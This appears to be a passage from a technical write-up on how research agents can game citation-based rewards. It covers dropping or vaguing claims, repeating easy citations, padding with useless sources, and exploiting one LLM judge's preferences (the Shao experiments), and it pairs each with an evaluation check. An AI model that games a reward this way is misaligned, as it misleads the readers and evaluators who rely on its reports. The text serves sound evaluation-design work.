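An agent can raise its citation score by making fewer or safer claims. Deleting the three badly cited claims gives the school passage a perfect citation reward, but the school board then learns nothing about exam marks or car crashes. An evaluation can detect this by reporting the number of supported claims as well as their share, and by scoring the content. Here the number stays at two and the rubric score falls to 0.25. A milder form of this occurred in Li and colleagues' legal reports, where revision made the citations more reliable but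 the evidence thinner.

Vague claims are harder to detect because the number of claims stays the same. Cole's study fully supports "Later start times may affect marks", but a study that found lower marks would support it too. The sentence would satisfy a rubric point that requires the report to discuss exam marks, but not one that requires it to state that mathematics marks rose at one school. Caution can also improve a report, since narrowing claim C to mathematics at one school would make it both better supported and more informative. The evaluator can check whether the source supports a more specific statement than the report makes.

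**Repeating easy citations.** Five rewordings of claim A raise the reward to 0.78 without adding information. Merging equivalent claims before scoring reveals the repetition, as does counting distinct sources.

Zhu and colleagues build a related check into their citation reward, which replaces the share of sources that resolve with

validity × (0.7 + 0.1 × spread + 0.2 × number of sources ÷ 6).

Validity combines the share of cited sources that resolve with the share of cited passages that are long enough to be meaningful. Spread measures whether the sources are spaced fairly evenly throughout the report. The number of sources includes each valid source only once, up to a maximum of six sources, so citing the same source 20 times adds no more than citing it once.

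These terms have little influence. The formula makes up 40% of the citation reward, which is 20% of the total, so perfect spread adds at most 0.008 to a total reward of 1. An agent could also earn the points by scattering six loosely related sources through the text. A report with good reason to put most of its citations in one section would earn slightly less.

**Adding useless sources.** Deleting the Brook citation would help the reader but lower DR Tulu's reward from 0.64 to 0.62. The judge evaluates Bell and Brook together and finds support for claim B, so it doesn't penalize Brook, which also counts as a source that resolves. ScholarQA-CS2 judges each citation separately, so removing Brook would raise the passage's precision on that benchmark from 0.625 to 0.75. DR Tulu's precision of 90.5 there suggests that it didn't learn to add many useless sources.

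An agent can also learn to satisfy one particular judge. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, a model that skipped training on examples earned the highest reward during reinforcement learning but did much worse on the benchmarks than the version trained on them. They suggest it may have exploited the preferences of the training judge, GPT-4.1-mini. DR Tulu's citation gains are more credible because ScholarQA-CS2 uses a different judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. But that judge is also an LLM, and Hwang and colleagues found it more lenient than people, so people would still need to assess a sample of claims from before and after training.
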